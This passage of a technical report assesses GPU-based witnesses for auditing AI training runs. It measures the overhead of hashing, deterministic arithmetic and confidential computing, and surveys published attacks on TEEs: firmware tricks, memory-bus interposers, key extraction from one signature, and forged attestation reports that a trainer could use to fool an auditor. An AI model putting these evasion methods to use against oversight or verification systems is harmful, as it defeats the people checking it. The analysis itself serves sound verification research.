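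Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the trainer's own commitments to slow training by 0.5% to 1.5%. They found reading the tensors from memory slowed training by 0.2%, while a simple hashing kernel slowed it by 1.6% to 3.3%, and they assume a better kernel would slow it less. The commitments cover about 35 GB per microbatch, which can be divided among the GPUs. A witness that hashed every input and output would give each GPU about 16 times as much work, so the 0.5% to 1.5% estimate does not apply to it.

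The hashing speed is also uncertain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report it for a "CUDA hashing kernel" but don't name the hash function, and Poseidon and SHA-256 could run at quite different speeds on a GPU. The researchers say the overhead still needs testing on H100s with realistic training jobs.

Hashing only a sample of the collectives would reduce the load most. The witness would number and describe every collective but hash a random 5% of them. It would have to choose the sample with a secret random number, because a trainer that knew the sample in advance could behave honestly in just those collectives. The auditor couldn't choose the sample later, because the GPUs soon overwrite their buffers.

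If a trainer falsifies one collective, there is a 95% chance that the witness doesn't hash it, but if the trainer falsifies 100, the chance that the witness hashes none of them is only 0.6%. The auditor can detect a falsified collective from its hash only by opening that entry, so the auditor would have to draw its re-execution samples from the hashed entries. For detecting undeclared jobs, the numbering matters more than the hashes, and numbering every collective adds almost no overhead.

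### Moving the hashing off the GPU

The trainer could send the tensors to a network card or another device for hashing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list SHA-256 speeds for several devices and describe these speeds as observed or projected.

| Device | SHA-256 speed | Basis | Time for 34 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA BlueField-3 | About 10 GB/s | Software on 16 Arm cores | 3.4 s |
| Marvell OCTEON 10 | 12–25 GB/s | Hardware unit | 1.4–2.8 s |
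| NVIDIA BlueField-4 | About 40 GB/s | Expected | 0.8 s |
| Dedicated FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) | 100 GB/s or more | Design target | 0.3 s |

A BlueField-3 would need more than twice the 1.6 seconds of computing time, even for a single copy of each sum. Its predecessor had a hardware unit for SHA-256, but NVIDIA removed it from the BlueField-3.

The tensors also have to reach the card. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s between a B200 and the guest in confidential mode, because only one CPU core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU. In the Llama example, each GPU produces inputs at an average of 22 GB/s, so that path could not carry them all. Sending one eighth of each output would take only 2.8 GB/s per GPU, which would fit, but the eight GPUs together would send 22 GB/s, still more than one BlueField-3 can hash.

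### Recording at the speed of NVLink

A hardware recorder on the NVLink ports would leave the GPU's compute units free, but it would have to keep up with short bursts at full link speed. NVIDIA has doubled that speed with each recent generation.

| GPU generation | Rated NVLink speed per GPU, both directions together | Recorders of 100 GB/s needed at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 900 GB/s | 9 |
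| Blackwell | 1,800 GB/s | 18 |
| Rubin | 3,600 GB/s | 36 |

Measured speeds come fairly close to these ratings. Asad and Grunseid tested four B200s without encryption and measured about 9,300 GB/s for one-way writes. That is probably the total for all 12 pairs of sender and receiver, in which case each pair would reach about 775 GB/s, compared with a rated 900 GB/s in one direction.

The Llama run uses, on average, less than a tenth of the capacity of Hopper's links. In a ring allreduce on eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of the tensor and receives the same amount, so a 67 MB tensor puts 235 MB through each GPU's ports. The run does 32 allreduces in 97 milliseconds, which averages 77 GB/s per GPU.

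A recorder with a speed of 100 GB/s would therefore keep up on average but not during an allreduce, when the GPUs have little else to do but wait. If D is the data per allreduce, b the speed of the link and h the speed of the recorder, each allreduce takes longer by

D × (1/h − 1/b).

On Hopper, a 100 GB/s recorder would add about 2.1 milliseconds to each allreduce, or 67 milliseconds per microbatch, and make training almost 70% slower. A recorder running at half the speed of the link would make training only about 9% slower. The recorder could also copy the traffic into protected GPU memory and hash it between bursts, but this would use memory space and bandwidth.

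Hashing at full speed looks feasible in new hardware. SHA-256 processes each 64-byte input in 64 rounds, and a circuit with a separate stage for each round can accept a new input every clock tick, provided that successive inputs come from different blocks of the tensor. At 1.5 gigahertz this gives 96 GB/s, so a Blackwell GPU would need about 19 circuits. This estimate is rough, but Blackwell already encrypts the same traffic in hardware with a modest loss of speed.

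### The price of repeatable arithmetic

Re-execution can check a recorded value only if the trainer's GPUs produce exactly the same bits twice. Normally the order of addition varies with the timing of parallel threads, which can change the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of keeping this order fixed. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, using FSDP.

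| Sequence length | Normal step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, the part of a layer that relates each token to earlier ones. This pass takes 23% to 82% longer in its repeatable mode, and the increase grows with sequence length. Making matrix multiplication repeatable adds about 0.8% to the step time, and making communication repeatable adds almost nothing.

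Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the same range to Llama 3.1 405B, extrapolating from a model with about one-sixtieth as many weights. At a given sequence length, attention is a smaller share of the work in a larger model, so the true overhead could be lower.

However, the test didn't use tensor parallelism, so it included none of the collectives that a GPU witness is mainly meant to record. Allreduces over the fast path, NVLS, are repeatable only up to 128 MB, which is enough for the 67 MB tensor for 2,048 tokens but not for the 268 MB tensor for Meta's actual 8,192-token sequences. In separate benchmarks, two other settings were repeatable but reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

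The better setting ran at 169 GB/s, which implies about 470 GB/s for the fast path. A node's 32 allreduces for 8,192 tokens would take 51 milliseconds at the better setting, compared with 18 on the fast path. That would add about 8% to a total of 390 milliseconds, within the 6% to 10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate. The same calculation for the slower setting gives about 38%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also suggest that the real effect may be small because communication overlaps with computation, though tensor parallelism allows little overlap.

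A trainer might avoid the slowdown by splitting each 268 MB allreduce into four 67 MB pieces, which the benchmarks suggest would be repeatable on the fast path. The custom kernel that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose may be safer for a witness, since confidential mode probably rules out NVLS. Nobody seems to have measured repeatable training with confidential mode on, so adding the separately measured overheads gives only a rough total.

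### Training in confidential mode

Asad and Grunseid's measurements are the most relevant because they trained models across eight B200 GPUs with encrypted NVLink. They ran each job twice on a server with Intel processors, once in a TDX confidential virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once with both protections off.

| Model | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown |
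|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, BF16, tensor-parallel | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model in FP8, an 8-bit format | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its groups of weights. Here the trainer spread those groups across the GPUs, so the GPUs had to exchange tokens.

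Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted collectives, but their bandwidth tests don't fully support this. On four B200s, encryption cut the speed of an allreduce from 185 to 156 GB/s. They list this as a 10% loss, but it is actually 16%, which means an allreduce would take 1.19 times as long. Collectives would therefore have to take up about 70% of the unprotected step to slow training by 13%. Even a step that consisted only of collectives would slow by only 19%, less than the 24% they measured for FP8.

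Unless encryption adds far more overhead on eight GPUs than on four, something else must contribute. Latency may be one cause, since a small write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. The time taken to start kernels may be another. Each launch took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode on a single GPU, and Asad and Grunseid put the added time at about 31 microseconds with eight. A witness in guest software that launched one hashing kernel before each of the 32 allreduces and another after could therefore add up to 2 milliseconds to the 97, unless the trainer grouped the launches.

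Confidential mode could cost more than the rest of the protocol. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to keep the added cost to a single-digit percentage, and estimate that their protocol would add $2 million to $10 million to a $100 million run, mostly for repeatable arithmetic. If cost rises in line with training time, an 11% to 13% slowdown from confidential mode would add another $11 million to $13 million, excluding the cost of the witness's hashing.

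An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much larger slowdowns in data-parallel training. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so the researchers emulated the encryption with their own GPU kernels. They compared the emulation with a real H100 in confidential mode, but only for a single GPU, so the comparison included no NVLink traffic.

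| Setup | Time per step, relative to unprotected training |
|---|---|
| Four GPUs, average of all models | 8.68 times |
| Four GPUs, GPT-2 XL | 41.6 times |
| Four GPUs, GPT-2 XL, after tuning | 3.03 times |
| Two GPUs, GPT-2 XL, after tuning | 1.62 times |
| Two GPUs, a GPT-2 model with FSDP | 1.21 times |

The slowdown grows with the number of GPUs because a ring allreduce on n GPUs takes 2(n − 1) steps, and each GPU encrypts one piece of data and decrypts another at every step. Each GPU therefore performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations, which is 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. The GPT-2 models also trained on one example at a time, which left little computation to offset the communication.

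These results have little bearing on Blackwell, which has dedicated encryption circuits, or on Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which leaves NVLink unencrypted. They are more useful as a warning about a software witness, which would repeat the same pattern if it hashed every piece at every step of the ring. It should instead hash each tensor once on the way in and once on the way out.

Lee and colleagues combined gradients into larger messages, which reduced the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and total encryption overhead by 90%. Gradients can be delayed and combined because the GPUs need them only at the end of the step. This tuning would not help with tensor parallelism, because its sums cannot be delayed.

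### Why inference results do not carry over

Most published measurements are of inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests. NVIDIA tested a B300 server running Qwen3.5-397B in FP8 and found that confidential mode lowered throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, which is near the favourable end of that range. NVIDIA gives no results for training.

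*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger slowdown for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a single H200. The confidential virtual machine was 62.8% slower than an ordinary one with one request at a time and 35.0% slower with 64. A single GPU has no NVLink traffic to encrypt, so NVLink encryption can't explain the slowdown. Software probably explains much of it. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34% to 39% on one B200 with standard software, but less than 1% for another model after they changed how the software copies results back to the CPU.

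GPUs exchange much more data at once in training than in inference. In inference, a model generates one token at a time for each request. With 32 simultaneous requests and a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, each allreduce carries about 1 MB, compared with 67 MB in the training example. The GPUs spend most of their time during inference reading weights from memory, so slower links hardly affect its speed.

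Reading the prompt is closer to training than generating the answer is, because the GPUs process many tokens together and exchange large tensors. Asad and Grunseid ran a mixture-of-experts model on eight B200s with 1,024-token prompts and varied the length of the answers. Throughput fell by 14.4% with 256-token answers but by only 1.1% with 2,048-token answers, because the slowdown in reading the prompt was spread over more tokens. Training has no low-overhead, token-by-token phase to offset the large exchanges, and its backward pass adds more of them.

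### Traffic between nodes

A run on many nodes would have another slowdown that the eight-GPU tests don't measure. In confidential mode, data for other nodes has to pass through the guest, at about 10 GB/s per GPU. The network cards in Meta's cluster ran at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s.

In Meta's layout, each GPU held about 3.2 billion of the model's weights before further sharding. For each update, it had to send roughly 12.7 GB of gradients and 6.3 GB of weights to other nodes, and receive about as much. This takes 0.4 seconds at 50 GB/s in each direction, and 1.9 seconds at 10 GB/s. If the single CPU core has to encrypt and decrypt in turn, the latter doubles to 3.8 seconds.

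An update on 16,384 GPUs takes about six seconds, by the same arithmetic. Trainers normally overlap this traffic with computation, which would be much harder if the traffic took 3.8 of those six seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between nodes, but Lee and colleagues also expect encryption on the CPU to be the main bottleneck there. Trusted I/O should remove most of this overhead once both GPUs and network cards support it.

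## How have trusted execution environments failed against someone who controls the machine?

A witness that runs in guest software depends on the CPU's TEE to prove which guest image the trainer started and to protect the witness's signing key and code from the trainer. Researchers have defeated both protections on AMD and Intel server processors. Some attacks need only software, while others need a cheap circuit board and a few minutes of physical access to the server.

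### Attacks that use only software

AMD's TEE, SEV-SNP, keeps a table in main memory that records each page's owner and permissions. The hardware checks this table before allowing a memory access. When the server switches SEV-SNP on, a security processor inside the chip writes the table's first entries. That processor runs only AMD-signed firmware.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) presents an attack that keeps those entries from reaching memory. The server's start-up firmware, the UEFI, sets some of the routing rules for the network inside the chip. A modified UEFI can leave these rules unlocked, and the host can then divert the security processor's writes. SEV-SNP appears to start normally, but the table still holds whatever the host put there. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, but no physical access.

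A host that controls the table can switch a running virtual machine into debug mode, then read and change its memory. AMD encrypts the debug setting, so the attacker can only scramble it, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. In 1,006 trials, this took 1.97 attempts on average, and the whole attack took about 1.6 milliseconds. The virtual machine can't detect the change because it has already passed attestation.

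The host can also replace a virtual machine's stored measurement. The researchers started an altered guest image and gave it the measurement of an approved one. AMD's security processor signed a valid report for the approved image every time. A trainer could use this attack to run a witness that records false values while the auditor receives a genuine AMD signature for the unaltered witness. The attack leaks no keys, and the report passes every certificate check.

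Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and said it could mitigate it. The researchers had tested only a Zen 5 server, the newest generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. They traced the attack to two faults. First, the security processor's firmware didn't check that the UEFI had locked the routing rules. An update can correct this, and they expect it to stop Fabricked if the security processor also rebuilds its map of memory after the lock. Second, the chip applied the rules for devices before the rules for memory when it handled the security processor's requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether fixing this would require a new CPU generation.

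The same part of the chip has since failed again. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor write values that the attacker chose. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so that its start-up checks pass while important protections remain uninitialised. Like Fabricked, Mior can produce valid reports for the wrong software.

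Other attacks exploit the CPU cores. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how a host can run its own code inside a guest by shifting the stack pointer, which marks a program's place in its working memory. *SKYFALL* describes an attack on the way AMD processors use a short hash of a value's address to guess where the value sits in the cache. Two addresses can share a hash, so an attacker's read can briefly return a value that a guest left behind.

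| Attack | Access needed | What fell | Processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Control over programs in the guest | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor and BIOS (the UEFI) | Guest memory and attestation reports | EPYC server processors | Firmware in August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
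| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Secrecy of the guest's state | EPYC server processors | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* gives the access requirements for Mior and Skyfall, and AMD's dates come from The Hacker News (2026). Skyfall only reads data, but that data could include the signing key of a witness that runs in guest software. With that key, the trainer could sign false records on any machine. StackWarp lets the host introduce code after start-up, and that code doesn't appear in the CPU's report.

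Intel's record against a malicious UEFI is less clear. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't repeat their experiments on Intel TDX because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review in which Google Project Zero considered a malicious UEFI and found no weakness, but complained about missing specifications and source code. Researchers have found information leaks in TDX. AMD's notice about one such study, *TDXRay*, describes a tool that traces a TDX guest's memory accesses from the host, down to single cache lines. AMD considers such leaks outside its own threat model and recommends constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

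### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and someone with physical access can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its socket. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built one for DDR5, the current type of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they spent under $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts. The interposer exposes only one memory channel, so attackers must also control the host's operating system to place the data they want on that channel.

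Intel and AMD encrypt everything on that channel, but the encryption is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise a value that appears twice. Chuang and colleagues used this to watch Intel's own attestation software sign a message. Signing requires a fresh secret number k, and the software looks up entries in a table in an order that depends on k. By recognising which entries it read, they recovered k. The signature satisfies

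s·k = z + r·d (mod n),

where d is the private key, z is a hash of the message, r and s make up the signature, and n is a public constant. Only d and k are secret, so anyone who learns k can calculate d. With small numbers, if z is 20, r is 3, s is 5 and k is 7, then 35 = 20 + 3d, and d is 5. A single signing operation was therefore enough to extract the key.

The key came from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. With it, the researchers could sign any TDX report for software that ran without protection on any CPU. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The program's constant-time code didn't protect the keys, because an attacker who can recognise the encrypted values can get around it. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide ciphertext from a probe on the bus.

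Chuang and colleagues then attacked NVIDIA's GPU attestation using Dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX guests. Their forged TDX reports let them present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for hosting notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The researchers relayed a genuine GPU report, without extracting an NVIDIA key or forging an NVIDIA signature. The binding described earlier, in which the guest puts a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU's report, does not protect against a trainer that can sign the CPU's report itself.

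TEE.fail only reads the bus, but other interposers change what the processor gets back from memory. KU Leuven (2025) announced one such attack, Battering RAM, and said an attacker with access to the motherboard could carry it out without leaving a trace. According to Intel (2025), Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, were specific to third-generation Xeon platforms with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. Intel suggested a stronger integrity mode, available on the newer processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

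That mode did not stop the attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), which used an interposer to make a memory module silently discard chosen writes. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly because the encryption does not verify that data is current. The parts cost $159 per system. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but this one runs at full speed. Once it is installed, which takes minutes, the attacker can do the rest through software.

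In Intel's default mode, DDRop could put another customer's virtual machine into debug mode. Intel's stronger mode prevents tampering with virtual machines that use a different encryption key, but it does not prevent an attacker from forging the measurement of its own virtual machine. That may reassure a cloud customer, but in an audit the virtual machine belongs to the trainer, so the stronger mode leaves open the attack that worries the auditor. SC Media reports that the effect on AMD is more limited and that neither maker can fix the problem with a simple software patch.

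### Why the makers exclude physical attacks

AMD announced no mitigations for the TEE.fail bus attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel also left its earlier position unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that microcode can't change the memory encryption in existing CPUs.

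This position has an engineering reason. SGX, Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, and a server needs about a terabyte. To detect old data, a processor has to track the latest version of every piece of memory and check it at each read, which takes extra storage and time. Intel gave up that protection so its server TEEs could cover far more memory. Chuang and colleagues say combining the protection with the larger memory needs further research.

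The makers also expect customers to choose an operator they trust to protect the machines physically. Intel says that anyone who relies on a report should understand how well the platform is physically protected. That seems reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud provider, because the provider has little to gain from tampering and would put its business at risk, but an auditor can't assume the same of a trainer.

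NVIDIA assumes a stronger adversary in one respect. As Gu and colleagues describe its threat model, an attacker may tap and alter the link between CPU and GPU, install different GPU firmware, or remove the GPU. But the GPU depends on a CPU whose maker excludes memory-bus taps from its own threat model. An attacker who is stopped at the CPU-GPU link can therefore try the memory bus, a few centimetres away.

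Some blockchain services let anyone join who presents a valid attestation report, so they share the auditor's problem that a machine's operator may be the attacker. One such service, BuilderNet, uses TDX to protect the assembly of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. Since then, several of these services have begun to require proof that a CPU is in a secure location, or to accept only CPUs from an approved list. Both measures would be hard to use in an audit, because the approved location would be the trainer's own data centre.

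### What researchers have found on the GPU side

A memory-bus interposer doesn't fit an H100's own memory, which is inside the processor's package and has no socket for a board, so the TEE.fail attack doesn't apply directly to GPU memory. That packaging doesn't protect a witness in guest software, which keeps its code and keys on ordinary memory modules, or Hopper's unencrypted NVLink traffic.

Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in NVIDIA's TEE itself. They identified six kinds of data path between guest and GPU, some of which leaked information to the host. They timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that large ones took noticeably longer, so a host could estimate how much data was moving. They could also see when the GPU logged a memory fault.

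The places where the host can interfere matter more to an auditor. Besides the command pointers and erasure signals described earlier, Gu and colleagues found unprotected pointers in a queue that the driver uses to start secure work. An attacker might be able to use these pointers to redirect the GPU to commands of their choice, although the GPU's signature check may still block them. The researchers call the overall effect a partial loss of integrity and recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data as well as the commands. None of their findings produced a forged GPU report or exposed the fused key. They tested one H100 at a time, with multi-GPU modes unavailable, so their results don't cover the switches or encrypted NVLink.

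Earlier attacks on NVIDIA GPUs include leaks through caches and electromagnetic emissions, weak isolation between partitions of one GPU, and code injection. Most of these assume that the attacker and victim run programs on the same GPU. A cloud tenant can avoid sharing by renting the whole GPU, but a witness has to share it with the trainer's programs to record what they exchange.

Rowhammer is one way for a program to change data without permission. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of cells in DRAM, the kind of memory used in both server modules and GPUs, can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In 2026, researchers demonstrated three Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, GDDRHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor. They used workstation or consumer cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas training GPUs such as the H100 and B200 use HBM.

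HBM is also DRAM, but its internal layout, refresh scheme and error correction can differ, so bit flips on a GDDR6 card don't show whether an H100 is vulnerable. Putting the memory inside the package keeps out a probe, but Rowhammer works through ordinary memory accesses by a program on the GPU, and the trainer writes that program. Error correction repairs isolated flips and can log them, which would give an auditor some warning. An attack that worked on HBM would threaten a witness that keeps its code or its latest chain value in GPU memory. A hardware witness could avoid this by keeping its key, counter and register in the processor chip.

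**Fault injection** disturbs a processor at a chosen moment, for instance by briefly lowering its voltage, so that it skips a check or miscalculates. StackWarp does something similar from software, and researchers used it to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. Signing programs often compute an RSA signature in two halves, one for each secret prime factor. If only one half is wrong, an attacker can use the faulty signature to work out a factor, and then the key. Schlüter and colleagues also cite older work by Buhren and others, who compromised an earlier version of AMD's TEE through the processor's power supply.

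NVIDIA's security processors similarly check signatures at start-up and guard a fused key. A well-timed fault there might allow unsigned firmware to run, and the trainer would have months to practise on its own hardware. The successful attacks described here were on AMD and Intel processors, so an attack of this kind on NVIDIA's remains only a possibility. But an auditor who plans to rely on the GPU's key should want independent fault-injection tests of the chip first, particularly because NVIDIA can't patch boot code in read-only memory after manufacture.

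### What a patch repairs

Firmware or microcode updates can block at least the published forms of Fabricked, Mior, StackWarp and Skyfall. The auditor can then require a minimum patch level, as the WhatsApp client does. An auditor could also require motherboards that accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which would make a modified UEFI harder to install. But SEV-SNP doesn't check for this feature, and large operators often have custom motherboards made.

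A patch can also arrive too late. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and according to Tom's Hardware it became public in April 2026. A large training run could begin and end in those eight months. The researchers point out that in confidential computing, cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers in order to install the patch, even though the providers may be the attackers. A trainer with its own data centre might similarly learn of a flaw before the auditor does. Once the flaw is public, the auditor can demand the update for the next run, but can't restore confidence in records that the vulnerable machine has already signed. For that period, the auditor has only the sampled proofs and the network tap.

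Today's servers will remain vulnerable to the bus attacks for as long as trainers use them. A future CPU could defeat these attacks by encrypting data differently at each write and checking that data is current. A trainer with physical possession could still try other attacks, such as injecting faults, opening the package, or connecting different hardware. Better chip design can make these attacks harder but can't rule them out.

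### One key or many

The damage from an extracted key depends on whether the auditor checks which server each key belongs to. Intel's certificates identify individual platforms, but a verifier that accepts any valid platform won't detect that one key is signing for a thousand machines. A trainer that extracted one Intel key could then forge the CPU reports for its whole cluster. If the auditor kept a register of each server's CPU key, the trainer would have to extract every key to do the same.

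NVIDIA gives each GPU its own fused key, so the same reasoning applies. Someone who extracted a GPU's identity key could certify a false attestation key and sign reports that claim any approved firmware, but only in the name of that GPU. If the same identity turned up in two nodes at once, the auditor would see it. (A leak or misuse of NVIDIA's own signing keys would affect every GPU, which is a separate question of trust in the maker.)

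This limit disappears when machines share a secret. Chuang and colleagues attacked the Secret blockchain network, which gave all its validators the same master key. After extracting a private key from one machine, they could obtain the master key and read the whole network's confidential data. A witness system should therefore give every node its own signing key, and no node's key should unlock another node's records.

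Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft. The machine from which Chuang and colleagues took the Intel key still had fully trusted status, and a machine can keep signing normally after the trainer has copied its key. Even after discovering the theft, the auditor may not know when it happened, and therefore which earlier records to reject. In Fabricked and DDRop, the genuine processor signs a false measurement, so there is no stolen key to revoke.

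A trainer may have to tamper with thousands of servers without being noticed. Meta's cluster of 16,384 GPUs, for example, would have 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. The number hardly matters for the software attacks, since a trainer already distributes firmware to all its servers and can distribute a modified version the same way. For DDRop, if one interposer per server is enough, the parts would cost about $326,000. Installation would take about 340 hours of work at ten minutes per server, and the trainer could do it while assembling the cluster, before the auditor expects any reports. A larger obstacle is that technicians would have to fit thousands of unexplained boards and keep quiet about them.

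A trainer might not need the whole cluster. Suppose it tampers with 5% of the servers, about 102 of them, to run an undeclared job. If the auditor opens m servers chosen at random, the chance of missing every altered one is roughly

0.95^m.

Opening 90 servers would find at least one board with 99% probability, provided that the boards are still in place and the inspectors recognise them. DDRop's board has to be there when the attacker interferes with memory, so surprise inspections could be quite effective against it. TEE.fail needs its board only until the attacker has the key, so inspectors would find nothing if the trainer extracted the keys and removed the boards before the first inspection. Seals or tamper-proof enclosures would have to be fitted before the trainer had been alone with the servers, either at the factory or during an inspected installation.

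Most of these calculations change if the witness doesn't need the CPU. Graphcore's design doesn't rely on trusting the CPU, and neither would an NVIDIA GPU with its own recorder, counter and signing key. A forged CPU report would then gain the trainer very little. To falsify the record across a whole cluster, the trainer would have to find a flaw in the GPU's firmware or hardware that works on every chip, or extract thousands of separate keys, probably destroying the chip packages in the process.

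## Which makers, keys and suppliers must the auditor still trust?

A trainer has to break into a GPU to falsify what the GPU signs. The GPU's maker wrote the firmware and issued the keys, so it could falsify this output without breaking in. Even if no outsider breaks the hardware, the auditor depends on several companies being honest and careful.

| What must be true | What a failure would let someone forge | Could the auditor notice? |
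|---|---|---|
| The GPU maker's root and other certificate keys are safe | Reports from GPUs that don't exist | Yes, with a register of real chips' public keys |
| Nobody kept a copy of a GPU's fused key | Reports in the name of a registered GPU | Only if the copy and the chip give conflicting answers |
| The firmware does what its maker says | A false record with a valid report | Not from the report |
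| The reference values are honest | Approval of altered firmware | Perhaps, by comparing lists with other customers |
| The revocation lists are honest and current | Reports signed with a key the maker knows has leaked | Only if the leak becomes public |
| The CPU maker meets the same conditions | The measurement of the guest that runs the witness | As for the GPU maker |
| The foundry, packager and shipper added nothing | Anything the added part can reach, including keys | Only by examining the hardware |

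Someone who stole a key used to certify NVIDIA's devices could generate a key pair on a laptop and certify it as a new H100. An auditor who accepts any valid certificate chain would accept this nonexistent GPU as real, but one who keeps a register of inspected chips would reject it. The register has to list each chip's public key, because the thief could copy a real serial number into the false certificate.

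Stealing the key that signs firmware is less useful. A GPU would start the thief's firmware, but its measured boot would put an unfamiliar hash in the report. To make that hash match, the thief would also need the key that signs NVIDIA's reference values. NVIDIA holds both keys, so this safeguard doesn't protect the auditor from NVIDIA. Approved firmware would pass every check even if it contained a hidden function.

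The GPU maker would still need the trainer's help to clear a guilty trainer, because a false record has to match the Merkle roots that the trainer publishes. It could make an honest trainer look guilty without that help. Its firmware could sign one wrong digest, or the maker could revoke the certificates of working GPUs. Either would be enough if the auditor treats every unexplained gap as a failed audit.

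### Who has an interest in the result?

NVIDIA is a separate company from most of the trainers an auditor would check, so its GPU could be a witness independent of the trainer. But those trainers are also NVIDIA's customers, and the company could lose sales if the witness exposed a large customer or even just slowed that customer's training.

NVIDIA also answers to the US government, which decides what it may export. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026 and has stopped selling the H200 there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the board rehired him at President Trump's urging, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). Huang told the Senate Banking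 Committee that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return.

An auditor who works for another country can't assume that NVIDIA would refuse if the US government asked it to alter a chip, though none of this shows that a government has asked. Pairing NVIDIA's GPUs with Intel's or AMD's CPUs spreads the trust over two companies, but both are American. On the Vera Rubin platform, NVIDIA makes the CPU as well. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider reliance on a handful of vendors a liability for international verification, where trust can't rest on one firm's supply chain.

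Some trainers design their own accelerators, as Google does with the TPUs it trains its models on. Such a trainer holds the maker's keys listed in the table, so it signs the attestation reports about its own training. The auditor would need someone else to hold the keys, or some way to inspect the design and the chips.

### The dispute between China and NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA sold to Chinese customers. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for locating NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit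 documents. The quoted statement doesn't describe a particular backdoor or how one would work.

NVIDIA replied with a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states, "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips," and argues against adding any. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. NVIDIA argues that any such access gives attackers a single point of failure to exploit.

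Neither statement settles the question, because an outsider can't confirm that a closed chip lacks a hidden function. If a GPU served as the witness, both sides would want to examine its design. The auditor would worry about a function that falsifies the record, and the trainer would worry about one that leaks its weights or lets a foreign government disable its cluster.

### What US law may soon require

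In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version doesn't require chipmakers to add location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

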